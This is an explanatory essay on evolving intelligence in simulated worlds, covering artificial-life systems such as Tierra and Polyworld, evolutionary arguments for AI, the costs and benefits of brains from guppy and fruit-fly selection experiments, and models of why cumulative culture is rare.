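# Evolving intelligence in simulated worlds

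## The idea of evolving a mind, and the puzzle it has to solve

Evolving intelligence in a simulated world means filling a computer with programs or simple creatures, letting them reproduce with small errors, and arranging things so that the cleverer ones leave more descendants. The idea comes from biology. Natural selection began with animals that had no nervous system and, in one lineage, produced animals that do mathematics, without anyone planning the steps. Researchers in artificial life, the field that simulates such processes, have been building these worlds since around 1990, and some of them hoped from the start to reach artificial intelligence (AI) this way. Philosophers have also argued more generally that if a blind process could make human minds, engineers should be able to make artificial ones.

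### Variation, inheritance and selection

Suppose owls hunt a population of mice at night. Some mice hear slightly better than others (variation), and their young tend to hear better too (inheritance). Owls catch fewer of the mice that hear better, so those mice leave more young on average (selection). After many generations most of the mice hear well, and the process continues as new mutations make some of them hear better still.

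Biologists call a creature's expected success in leaving descendants its fitness, which always depends on the environment. On an island without owls, sharper ears would not raise a mouse's fitness. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait translate into differences in fitness, and even weak pressure adds up over generations. Suppose a new variant makes up one in ten thousand copies of a gene and leaves one per cent more copies per generation than its rival. After a thousand generations, it would make up about two thirds of the copies, ignoring chance.

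Luck matters, though, especially in small populations. As a rule of thumb, genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies, outweighs any fitness advantage smaller than about one divided by the population size. An advantage of 0.1% therefore makes little difference in a population of a hundred creatures but a considerable difference in a population of a million.

The same loop runs in a computer. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Suppose a simulated creature has a smell sensor on each side and only two weights. It multiplies the left smell by one weight and the right smell by the other, adds the results, and turns left if the sum is positive and right if it is negative. With weights of 0.2 and 0.1, it turns left whenever it smells anything, so it moves in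 circles. The computer then makes fifty copies, with a random change to one weight in each. Most copies still circle, but one has weights of 0.2 and −0.2. It turns towards whichever side smells stronger, finds food, and becomes the parent of the next fifty.

Neuroevolution changes neural networks by mutation and selection instead of by gradient training. Gradient training calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and corrects the weights to reduce it. Neuroevolution doesn't need this calculation, only a way for the better copies of a network to leave more offspring. MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved* describes how Kushagra Tiwary and colleagues put hundreds of agents, each with a one-pixel eye and a small neural network, into a game-like physical world. They varied the agents' features slightly and watched which kinds of vision emerged over the generations.

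### Where the selection comes from

Simulated worlds differ most in what determines which creatures reproduce. In the simplest ones, creatures only have to survive and copy themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) described seeding it with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. He set the programs no task, but parasites emerged, followed by programs immune to them and then programs that exploited the parasites.

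A designer with a specific goal usually writes a fitness function, an explicit score that decides which candidates reproduce. For the smell-guided creatures, the score could be how much food each one eats in a minute, and the program would copy the winner. Computer scientists call programs that search this way genetic or evolutionary algorithms. Ray considered them poor models of life. He argued that if the simulator does the copying and ranks candidates by preset criteria, the creatures cannot invent their own ways of succeeding, and the process comes to a dead end. He wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms. He conceded that Tierra still fell far short of the burst of animal forms in the Cambrian period.

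The remaining set-up makes populations compete with each other. In coevolution, two populations, or a population and its set of tasks, change in response to each other. For example, faster foxes lead to faster rabbits, which lead to even faster foxes. Nobody has to write harder tests, because improving opponents provide them. Yaeger reports in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* that John Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms, found predation essential to the evolution of complex genomes in his ECHO simulation.

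Most working systems mix these set-ups. Avida, which a group at Caltech created in 1993 on Tierra's example, is a world of self-copying programs in which experimenters can also reward particular abilities. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) explains that part of the selection is implicit, since faster replicators have a better chance of leaving offspring. Experimenters add the rest. In *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations of digital organisms* (2016), programs that performed certain logic functions gained "merit", which raised their fitness, so selection for those functions was strong.

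Polyworld, Larry Yaeger's simulation from the early 1990s, is a flat world in which creatures with neural-network brains see, eat, fight and mate. Their genes fix the layout of the brain, and its connections change with experience, so the creatures can in principle learn as well as evolve. Yaeger's runs often began with a makeshift fitness function that gave points for eating, mating, moving, living out a full lifespan and dying with energy to spare. He switched it off once a population could keep up its numbers through births alone, leaving "no fitness function except survival". Some populations reached that point at once, and others never did. One of Yaeger's aims was to find a path to AI, but his simulations were tiny. The larger runs had about 300 creatures with up to about 200 neurons each, and 500 generations took about a week.

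Even a survival-only world contains a lot of design. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* recounts that before Tierra, Steen Rasmussen at Los Alamos released self-copying programs into a virtual computer, and the populations soon died out because the programs kept overwriting their neighbours. In Tierra, Ray gave each creature a block of memory that no other creature could write to. He also invented a machine language with only 32 instructions, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that does not run. Selection could work only after he had made these choices.

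### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means learning, memory, planning and problem-solving that carry over to new situations. Carrying over matters most, because a creature that always turns towards the stronger smell behaves well in a world where food smells but not in any other. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is similarly practical and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, leaving aside whether the system is conscious. He also allows that there may be no single quantity to measure, in which case systems can be compared on specific capacities, such as programming or some kind of reasoning.

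Counting neurons is easier than testing behaviour in new situations, and it gives a reasonable rough ranking of animal intelligence. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec matched about a thousand neurons to slugs and worms, a million to the quick but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, and a hundred billion to animals of near-human intelligence. The ranking fails near the top because, as Moravec noted, the sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* compares the size of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Flattened out, a human's would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one, and a rat's a postage stamp. The article nonetheless finds a purely quantitative explanation incomplete and looks to some specialisation, such as the one for language.

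Human ability also owes much to cumulative culture, meaning socially learned knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Neuron counts don't measure this contribution. Moravec suspected that humans might not be the most individually intelligent animals, only the ones whose culture had developed furthest.

Simulations can use neural complexity as a subtler stand-in for intelligence. Yaeger and his collaborators measured it in Polyworld's brains. Roughly, it is high when groups of neurons do different things but still influence one another. According to the project's website, *Polyworld*, complexity rose significantly over evolutionary time. Because complexity can also grow by drift, they then compared ordinary "driven" runs with "passive" ones, in which genes changed at random without selection. They could also use complexity as the fitness function. A population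 bred that way would have complex brain activity by construction, but its members might still be unable to solve an unfamiliar problem.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec was optimistic because intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates share a simple ancestor with a primitive nerve net, and each line evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately. Birds use other parts of the forebrain to do what mammals do with the cortex. Moravec concluded that anything that evolved naturally cannot be impossibly difficult to design. He compared AI to aviation before the aeroplane, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that flight was possible.

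Chalmers gave the argument its usual form:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then humans can produce AI of at least human level before long (he allows centuries).

It follows that, barring disasters or a decision not to build it, there will be such AI. The reasoning behind the conditional premise is that people have forethought, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to do the same job much faster. Chalmers anticipated the objection that evolution may have needed a history too complex to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He responded by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the link from evolution to engineering look stronger, but a critic who thinks human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke will now reject the claim about what evolution did.

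The conclusion also leaves the method open. Chalmers listed artificial evolution alongside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning, and separately discussed whether such methods could go beyond the human level. This openness is a weakness for anyone who intends to evolve a mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) addressed it in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* by separating two arguments.

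Their argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence about the problem, whatever method engineers go on to use:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

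Their argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. In this version, engineers would use one particular method, running evolution again, and would get comparable results.

Both arguments depend on the term "non-hard". Shulman and Bostrom use it to mean that small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and that evolution completes this path on most planets with life. Such a path consists of stepping stones, which are simpler abilities that are rewarded in themselves and make a harder one reachable. The existence of humans does not establish that the path is smooth, because the evidence is biased by an observation selection effect. Only worlds with observers are observed,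 so however rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who wonders about it lives on a world where it did.

Beyond that shared premise, the arguments fail for different reasons. The argument from problem difficulty depends on confidence in engineers' abilities, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for those abilities has to come from outside the evolutionary record. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need evolution as evidence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* raises the opposite worry about Moravec's analogy. Birds took billions of generations to evolve, so engineers might have had to breed flying machines through repeated crashes. Engineers did not need to do this, and the article's data on engines support those who expected flight once engines were powerful enough. However, flight is only one technology, and it was chosen as an example with hindsight.

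The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs computation instead. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and FLOPS (with a capital S) is the number of them per second. Shulman and Bostrom judged a straightforward re-run of evolution to be far from feasible unless shortcuts greatly reduced the computation required. So even if no one ever evolves a mind, the argument from problem difficulty could still prove right through some other method.

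### Why so little of it?

If intelligence is so useful, it is odd that most organisms lack it. Shulman and Bostrom cite counts of some 4–6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today and about 10¹⁹ insects, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. Brainless organisms are very successful at leaving descendants. A contributor to *Life In The Universe*, a conference volume, distinguished the question of whether living things tend to become more complex from the question of whether greater intelligence generally helps them survive and reproduce.

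Moravec wrote in *Robots That Rove* that intelligence "seems to follow from mobility", because a moving animal meets challenges and opportunities that a stationary one does not. But mobility alone cannot be enough, since insects move about constantly and many of the smaller ones may have only a few thousand neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom note that extra intelligence can require more energy and delay maturity, and that an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. When these disadvantages outweigh the benefits, selection favours simpler animals. Selection also acts only on immediate advantages, so a population can settle into a good-enough way of living from which most small changes lower fitness, even though better ways exist. Intelligence may then stop increasing while selection continues.

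A designer therefore has to supply what most natural environments lack. The benefits of learning and planning must outweigh their drawbacks, and creatures must live long enough to gain from them. The world must also offer stepping stones toward intelligence, and new tasks or rivals once the old ones are no longer challenging. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests in an artificial environment that favours abstract reasoning over fast reflexes. This would avoid much of the waste of natural evolution, but it also brings back Ray's objection to fitness functions, because the population would get better at whatever its designer thought to test.

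## When intelligence pays for an animal, and when it does not

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Many other animals also use a lot of energy on their brains. To find the drawbacks and benefits, biologists have compared hundreds of species and bred fish and flies for larger brains or better learning to see what else changed.

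### What a brain costs

When food runs short, an animal can save energy by moving less, growing more slowly or putting off breeding, but it cannot cut its brain's energy supply in the same way. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that the body keeps supplying the brain during starvation, and that interrupting this supply generally does lasting damage. An animal therefore needs a brain small enough to feed in the worst weeks of the year, even if a larger one would be useful the rest of the year.

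Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik built the expensive brain hypothesis on this reasoning in 2009. According to the hypothesis, a species can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in energy more reliably or uses less of it for something else, such as digestion, growth or reproduction. This would help explain why species that seem to need similar abilities have brains of such different sizes. Social carnivores and monkeys, for example, face similar demands from group life but differ greatly in brain size relative to body size.

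Young animals have the most trouble getting enough energy for a large brain. A mammal's brain has largely finished growing by weaning, long before its body has, so a juvenile spends a larger share of its energy on its brain than an adult does. A brain that is still forming and pruning connections also uses more energy per gram than a mature one, and the play it needs to develop properly uses still more. A juvenile is also small, inexperienced and low in the social order, so it is worse than an adult at getting food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because an animal growing a large brain unaided would need food that only an animal with a finished large brain is good at finding.

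Learning also takes time. Many mammals can recognise foods and handle the simple ones by around weaning, but they master harder skills later, such as extracting hidden food and especially using tools. Species with larger brains tend to reach adulthood later and reproduce more slowly. Each extra year before breeding adds to the risk that an animal will die without leaving any young.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that these drawbacks slow evolution in a second way. A variant that improves intelligence spreads slowly if its net benefit is small. While few animals have that variant, any later improvement that depends on it also has less chance to spread.

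### How long an animal has to live

An invented example shows how survival decides whether learning pays. Suppose the ability to learn costs an animal c = 0.5 offspring, because of the food and time that go into its brain. The animal is born in season 0 and spends its early life learning. From season L = 2 on, its skills give it b = 0.1 extra offspring in every season in which it is alive. If it survives each season with probability s, it is alive in season t with probability s^t. The expected benefit is the sum over all seasons from L on:

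b × (s^L + s^(L+1) + s^(L+2) + …) = b × s^L / (1 − s)

Learning benefits the animal if this sum exceeds c. With s = 0.9, the sum is 0.1 × 0.81 / 0.1 = 0.81 offspring, which is more than the 0.5 lost to learning. With s = 0.6, it is 0.1 × 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.09, and the animal would have done better without the ability. The sum is smaller at s = 0.6 because only 36% of animals reach season 2, compared with 81% at s = 0.9, and because those that do can expect 2.5 productive seasons instead of ten.

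Learning becomes worthwhile at a survival rate of about 0.85. At 0.84 its benefit is 0.44 offspring, which is too little, while at 0.86 it is 0.53, which is enough. The longer learning takes, the higher the survival rate must be. At a survival rate of 0.9, learning is still worthwhile if it takes six seasons, but not if it takes seven.

This arithmetic is behind Shulman and Bostrom's remark that excessively deadly environments make intelligence less valuable. But the example treats survival as a fixed property of the environment, and an animal may be able to use its intelligence to stay alive. Learning does little for an animal whose main danger is a sudden frost, but it could help one whose predators mostly catch the careless a lot, even if both have the same chance of dying this season.

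Comparisons between species suggest that intelligence prevents some deaths. According to van Schaik and colleagues, larger-brained mammals and birds are better at avoiding predators, and larger-brained species more often survive when people introduce them to new areas. Larger brains are also associated with longer maximum lifespans in birds, frogs and most mammals, but not in reptiles. The correlation with lifespan could arise because larger brains lengthen lives or because long lives make larger brains worth having.

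### When learning beats instinct

Even for a long-lived animal, learning is useful only if it works better than an inborn response, which works from the first day. If the berries that are poisonous today also poisoned an animal's distant ancestors, selection can produce an inborn dislike of them, and no animal has to fall ill to learn to avoid them. So learning seems to be useful mainly in a changing world. But too much change makes learning useless, because what an animal learned yesterday may be wrong today.

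In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguished change between generations from change within a lifetime. Learning is most useful when conditions often change from one generation to the next, which makes inborn responses unreliable, but stay much the same within a lifetime, so experience remains a reliable guide.

In a simplified version of the idea, an animal must choose between red and blue berries, and one colour is poisonous. The best inborn preference gets a share p of the choices right, while relying on the latest experience gets a share q right. Learning is better if q − p is greater than the loss from learning itself, measured on the same scale.

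If red berries are safe 95% of the time, p is 0.95, and even a perfect learner gains only five percentage points. If the safe colour changes at random between generations but never within a lifetime, p is 0.5 and q is close to 1, so learning gains almost fifty points. If the colour changes at random every hour, both are 0.5 and the effort of learning is wasted. Learning is no more useful in this hourly world, which changes most often of the three, than in a world that never changes.

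Learning and inborn responses also affect each other over the generations. Kawecki's *Evolutionary ecology of learning* describes a fruit fly experiment that gave the first direct evidence for an old idea, that learning can speed up genetic evolution in some circumstances and slow it down in others. Learning may keep a population alive in a new habitat long enough for inborn responses to evolve. But if every animal quickly learns the right response, being born with it brings little advantage.

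### Fruit flies bred for learning

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) created conditions that should favour learning. They first exposed flies to one of two flavours, orange or pineapple, together with bitter quinine, and then let them choose which flavour of substrate to lay their eggs on. Flies that associated the flavour with the bitterness, and then avoided laying eggs on it, had an advantage. Since either flavour could be the bitter one, an inborn dislike of orange would not have worked.

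Mery and Kawecki continued this selection for 51 generations. Within about 20, the selected flies had become markedly better learners than unselected flies. According to Kawecki, the improvement carried over to another learning task, so selection had changed more than the flies' response to fruit. The improvement came quickly, evidently because wild flies already carried genetic variation for better learning that natural selection had left unused.

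In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) showed that as fruit fly populations became better at learning, their larvae became weaker competitors, consistently across the replicate populations. The flies had this disadvantage whether or not they ever used their ability, so it must come from having the ability and not from forming particular memories. Kawecki suggests that such trade-offs could be one reason fruit flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could.

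Selection can reduce learning ability when food is poor. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that fruit flies became worse learners as they adapted to a poor diet. This fits the idea that starvation limits the resources an animal can put into its nervous system.

Long life and learning can also compete directly. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, tested flies from long-lived populations on learning about smells. Early in life, these flies learned almost 40% less well than others, although the difference disappeared with age. Flies bred for better learning, in turn, had shorter lives. These results are compatible with the break-even example, in which long life makes learning worthwhile, because that example is about the return on learning, while the flies show what happens in a body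 with limited resources. An animal likely to live long has more to gain from learning, but also more reason to put resources into keeping its body in repair.

The disadvantages of learning are not always so large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps, insects whose young develop inside or on other insects, that researchers had selected for fast learning. Their lifespan, fat reserves, body size and number of eggs did not differ from those of control wasps. A disadvantage showed up only after the researchers stopped selecting, when the wasps' learning ability gradually fell back to its original level. It fell more slowly in lines where selection had only been weakened. Something must have been working against the fast learners, but either it was much weaker than in the flies or the comfortable laboratory conditions hid it.

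### Guppies bred for large and small brains

Selecting animals for learning does not show how their brains change. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden instead selected guppies, small tropical fish from Trinidad, for brain size. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) reported the first results in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*.

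Because a guppy's brain can only be weighed after death, the researchers let pairs breed before killing the parents, weighing their brains, and calculating brain size relative to body length. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the top fifth of pairs and, in separate lines, from the offspring of the bottom fifth. They ran the experiment three times in parallel, starting with 75 pairs each time, and never mated full siblings. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 9% larger than those in the small-brained lines, with no difference in body size.

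In the first learning test, the researchers trained fish to expect food next to either two or four symbols, then showed them the symbols without food to see which way they swam. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but males showed no effect of brain size. The biologists Healy and Rowe challenged the conclusion that larger brains had improved learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

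The male result might have meant that brain size matters less in males, or only that food was the wrong reward. Female guppies can raise more young if they eat more, while males' reproduction is limited mostly by access to females. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) therefore tested 36 males in a maze with two dead ends and a receptive female at the finish. Each male had one attempt a day for two weeks. On the first day, brain size made no significant difference to search times. Over the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average, compared with 86 for small-brained males. The lines did not differ in swimming speed, and by then they were equally quick to leave the start, so neither physical fitness nor eagerness seems to explain the gap.

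But the large-brained fish had fewer offspring, and their guts were smaller, by 8% in females and 20% in males. The gut result supports Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis, that larger brains evolve only if other organs that use a lot of energy shrink to compensate. They had humans in mind. Human brains are three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans use about as much energy per kilogram of body weight and have a relatively small gut.

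A fish with a smaller gut might compensate by eating more or digesting better. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, found no clear sign of either, but this is weak evidence against compensation. Guppies produce so little waste that the researchers had to pool it into twelve samples to measure digestion. Large-brained females ate about 47 pellets per feeding and small-brained females ate about 37, but the amounts varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The clearest result was that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. Males grew at the same rate whatever their brain size, and after two years large-brained and small-brained fish of either sex did not differ in body size.

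Large brains also shortened the guppies' lives. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies in separate tanks, safe from predators and with nearly as much food as they could eat, until they died of natural causes. Small-brained fish lived 1,274 days on average and large-brained fish 1,044, about 18% less. The effect was similar in both sexes and appeared in all three replicates. Earlier work had also found a weaker innate immune response in the large-brained lines, so they may have been devoting fewer resources to maintaining their bodies.

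But those tanks gave the fish almost no use for intelligence. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, built six artificial streams with shallows and hiding places and put 800 guppies in each. After a settling-in period, they added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week. After about three months with the predator, 50.2% of large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of small-brained females. For males the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, so being easier to see may have cancelled out any benefit from being more intelligent.

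In females, the same inherited increase in brain size shortened life in a safe tank but improved survival near a predator. From this, Kotrschal and colleagues predict that larger brains should go with slower ageing where intelligence prevents deaths, and with faster ageing where it does not. This qualifies Shulman and Bostrom's remark about deadly environments, because danger can favour intelligence when being clever helps an animal survive it.

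It is still unclear whether the larger brain would be a net benefit. The streams contained nearly unlimited food, so the fish never had to sustain a large brain through a food shortage. None of these experiments combined predators with hunger and counted offspring over a whole lifetime. In *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello told National Geographic that she was concerned about extending the conclusion beyond guppies. Species seem to make different trade-offs for large brains, and she wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

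### Parents who pay for their young's brains

Guppies give birth to live young and then leave them to feed themselves. Mammals and most birds feed their young, and this may be how they escape the bootstrapping problem. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that large brains evolved together with parental provisioning, meaning all the energy parents put into their young, from egg yolk and milk to food and warmth. In the break-even example, parents bear much of the cost c before the young animal could do so itself, and they protect it through the seasons when it is still learning. As a result, the parents can raise fewer young.

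Birds are a good test case because some chicks find their own food from the day they hatch, while others sit helpless in a nest. Self-feeding chicks hatch with more developed brains but grow into adults with smaller brains for their body size. In a study of 1,176 bird species, Griesser and colleagues found that adult brain size coevolved closely with how long parents provide for their young. Brain growth across vertebrates fits this pattern, since it tends to be fast while parents provide for the young and slows sharply once the young have to support themselves.

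In mammals, brain size increases with the help mothers get feeding or carrying their young. Help from fathers has a stronger effect than help from other group members, possibly because the number of other helpers varies too much to rely on. A similar pattern appears outside the warm-blooded groups, in sharks and rays. Species whose mothers nourish their young beyond the yolk have relatively larger brains, although this does not hold for species heavier than 100 kg.

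Reptiles fit the hypothesis less well. If provisioning makes it easier to evolve a large brain, brain weight should rise more steeply with body weight in the groups that provide for their young. It rises with roughly the 0.57 power of body weight in birds and 0.59 in mammals, but only 0.46 in amphibians and 0.41 to 0.50 in fishes. Reptiles mostly lay their eggs and leave, yet their exponent is 0.56. Van Schaik and colleagues reply that reptiles can keep themselves warm while active by seeking out sunny or shady places. This may be true, but it suggests that body temperature explains some of the difference that the hypothesis attributes to parental care.

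In the bird study, the usual correlations of brain size with group size, long-lasting social bonds and habitat almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for parental provisioning. Behaviour that directly affects the energy balance, such as long-distance migration, was still associated with brain size. Social life may never have been the main cause of large brains in birds. Alternatively, raising chicks and living in groups may draw on the same abilities, and researchers may be able to measure chick-raising more accurately.

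The second reading leads to an argument for why intelligence might become general. A brain has to help an animal get enough food to maintain that brain and to build the next generation's brains, and it is useless unless it also improves survival or reproduction. If each of these jobs needed its own specialised ability, a larger brain would seldom be a net benefit. An ability such as flexible problem-solving or self-control helps with all of them, so selection can favour it more easily. Provisioning also gives the young safe time to practise and, in some species, to learn from adults, which is where cumulative culture begins.

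All these comparisons between species reveal correlations but can rarely establish causes, as Gonda, Herczeg and Merilä (2013) stress in *Evolutionary ecology of intraspecific brain size variation*. Parents that provide more might make large brains possible, but large brains might also make parents better providers. Van Schaik and colleagues expect both to be true and say that separating the effects in such feedback will require new statistical methods. Breeding experiments like those with guppies can establish causes, but nobody has run one on parental care for long enough to see brains evolve in response.

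### The octopus

Octopuses meet almost none of the conditions in these theories. Most species live only a year or two, breed once and die. The mother guards her eggs but usually dies around the time they hatch, so the young get no food, protection or lessons from her. Yet octopuses learn quickly, explore new objects and work out how to open containers. In slides that the research institute MIRI published, Shulman groups octopuses with crows and elephants as animals whose intelligence evolved relatively easily from a flatworm-like ancestor.

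Intelligence can benefit even a short-lived animal, because the break-even calculation compares the time needed for learning with the time left to use what has been learned. An animal that learns to open a crab in an afternoon can benefit from it within a month. Suppose each season in the example is a week and an octopus survives each week with probability 0.95. Only about 7% of such animals would live for a full year. With the other numbers unchanged, the sum is 0.1 × 0.9025 / 0.05, or about 1.8 offspring, well above the 0.5 offspring given up.

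Octopuses may also avoid the bootstrapping problem without help from parents. Their brains keep growing with their bodies, so a hatchling only has to feed a tiny brain. Most hatchlings die very young, before much food has gone into growing their brains. The survivors grow larger brains using food they catch themselves. This works only if a small, unfinished brain is already good enough for a small octopus's way of life.

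To explain how octopuses benefit from intelligence, biologists often start with the shell that their ancestors lost. Without a shell, an octopus is a soft, nutritious meal that has to hide, disguise itself or escape. It also hunts many kinds of prey that need different handling. Intelligence may therefore be able to prevent the kinds of death it faces, as with the female guppies. This explanation is plausible, but people devised it already knowing that octopuses are intelligent, and other soft-bodied animals, such as slugs, lost their shells without becoming clever. Octopuses do show that long life and parental care are not strict requirements for intelligence.

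### How far brain size stands in for intelligence

The octopus also shows why brain size can be a poor measure of intelligence. Well over half of its neurons are in its arms, outside its brain. Gonda and colleagues note that even among vertebrates, researchers disagree about what brain size indicates, and many use it for lack of anything better. A brain can be large because it processes a lot of sensory information or controls complicated movements. Some fish that sense electric fields, for example, have an enormous cerebellum.

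The environment in which an animal grows up also affects its brain size. Captive guppies develop smaller brains than wild ones. In one experiment that Gonda and colleagues describe, adding a single rock to the tank enlarged the cerebellum of very young salmon. A difference in brain size between two wild populations may therefore be due mostly to where the animals grew up rather than to their genes.

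Comparisons within a species are more informative because its members have much the same senses and movements. In humans, brain size explains a modest but consistent part of the variation in intelligence, and van Schaik and colleagues cite similar results in chimpanzees and a species of thrush. The guppy experiments provide stronger evidence because the researchers changed brain size themselves and found that larger-brained fish learned better. But they may have changed other traits too. Large-brained guppies are also more exploratory and have a weaker hormonal stress response, which could help in some tests.

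The toughest of these tests measured whether larger brains help an animal apply what it has learned to a new situation. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, trained 96 female guppies to find food under a red or a yellow disc. Large- and small-brained fish learned this equally well, with 98% and 93% correct choices on the last day. The researchers then switched the rewarded colour every week, ten times in all. A fish that understood the pattern could try the other colour as soon as the old one stopped yielding food.

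Within each week, the large-brained fish learned the new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, which the researchers took as a sign that they remembered the old colour better. But instead of getting better at switching, both groups did worse as the weeks went on, and by the end they chose correctly only about two thirds of the time. Since neither group learned the rule, the test doesn't show whether fish with still larger brains would have. In an earlier generation of the same lines, the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons than the small-brained ones, which was enough for faster learning but not for a strategy that carried over from one week to the next.

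## Why human-level intelligence appeared only once

Crows, elephants and octopuses each became fairly clever, in lineages that separated hundreds of millions of years ago, but only humans went on to farm, write and do mathematics. Better individual brains can explain only part of this difference, because nobody could work out alone most of what a human adult knows. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* that the same kind of brain lets the !Kung San find water in the Kalahari and the Inuit live on Arctic ice. The two peoples differ in the knowledge each has built up over many generations. Explaining human intelligence therefore partly means explaining why other clever animals have so little cumulative culture.

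### Copying that adds up

Many animals learn from each other. Young rats come to like foods they smell on the fur of other rats. Boyd and Richerson cite a review with 97 examples of socially learned feeding habits, in animals from baboons to lizards. But a rat could have discovered the food by itself, so this kind of learning doesn't build up over generations. In 1996 the only well-documented cases of learning that did build up were in humans, songbirds with local song dialects and perhaps chimpanzees.

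Boyd and Richerson attribute the difference to how animals learn from one another. Suppose an early human ancestor discovers that striking rocks together produces sharp flakes. Companions who spend time at the same rocks may then make the same discovery themselves, which biologists call local enhancement. If one of them finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement is lost when its inventor dies, because every newcomer has to work out the technique alone. In observational learning, a youngster watches how an adult strikes the rock and begins with the improved technique, so the next generation can build on anything it adds.

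Being clever and sociable does not seem to be enough for an animal to learn by observation. Capuchin monkeys use tools and live in groups where there is plenty to watch, but good laboratory evidence suggested that they do not learn this way. Boyd and Richerson caution that observational learning may be more common than the evidence suggests, because most researchers credit an animal with it only after ruling out every simpler explanation.

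### Why the first steps do not pay

Learning by observation probably needs special brain machinery, which is wasted unless others know something worth copying. Boyd and Richerson built two mathematical models of this start-up problem.

In the first, a skill adds g offspring. An animal works it out alone with probability p, and in each generation the environment changes with probability e, which makes the old skill useless. Some animals can also copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, but this capacity costs them K offspring whether or not they use it. If learning takes the same effort either way, the first copier in a population gains

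p × (1 − e) × (1 − p) × g

The three factors before g are the chances that the animal the copier watches has the skill, that the skill still works, and that the copier would not have worked it out anyway.

Suppose p = 0.05, e = 0.01 and g = 1. The first copier gains 0.047 offspring. Once every animal copies, the skill passes from one generation to the next until the environment changes, and on average 84% of the population has it. Replacing the first p with 0.84 raises the gain to 0.79, about seventeen times as much. A capacity for copying that reduces an animal's offspring by 0.3 would therefore persist in a population of copiers, but it could not spread among animals that learn alone.

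A lucky animal could still discover this skill by itself. In the second model, knowledge accumulates beyond what any individual could reach. Suppose each learner closes 10% of the gap between the behaviour it starts with and the best possible behaviour. A lone learner always starts from its inborn behaviour, so it never gets past 10%. The first imitator starts where a lone learner finished and reaches 19%. After twenty generations in a constant environment, a population of imitators would have closed 88% of the gap. But these later gains cannot make selection favour the first imitator. Boyd and Richerson call this obstacle an "adaptive valley".

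The depth of the valley depends on how many others a learner can watch. With the numbers above, an animal that watches ten others and copies any skilled one among them gains 0.38 offspring even if it is the first copier, so a capacity that reduces offspring by 0.3 could still spread. *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution* (Denton, Ram and Feldman, 2023) extended the first model in several directions. In a talk of the same title, Denton (2024) reported that the start-up problem disappears in the original version if learners observe enough others. The problem persists at larger numbers of observed animals if the population is finite, or if learners partly copy at random or follow the majority instead of choosing successful animals to copy. Watching more animals would also do little to spread knowledge that no animal can discover alone, since none has it at the start.

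Individuals that can copy one another may still not share what they know. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) models how free copying can reduce innovation and how innovators may respond by hiding their knowledge, which leaves others nothing to build on.

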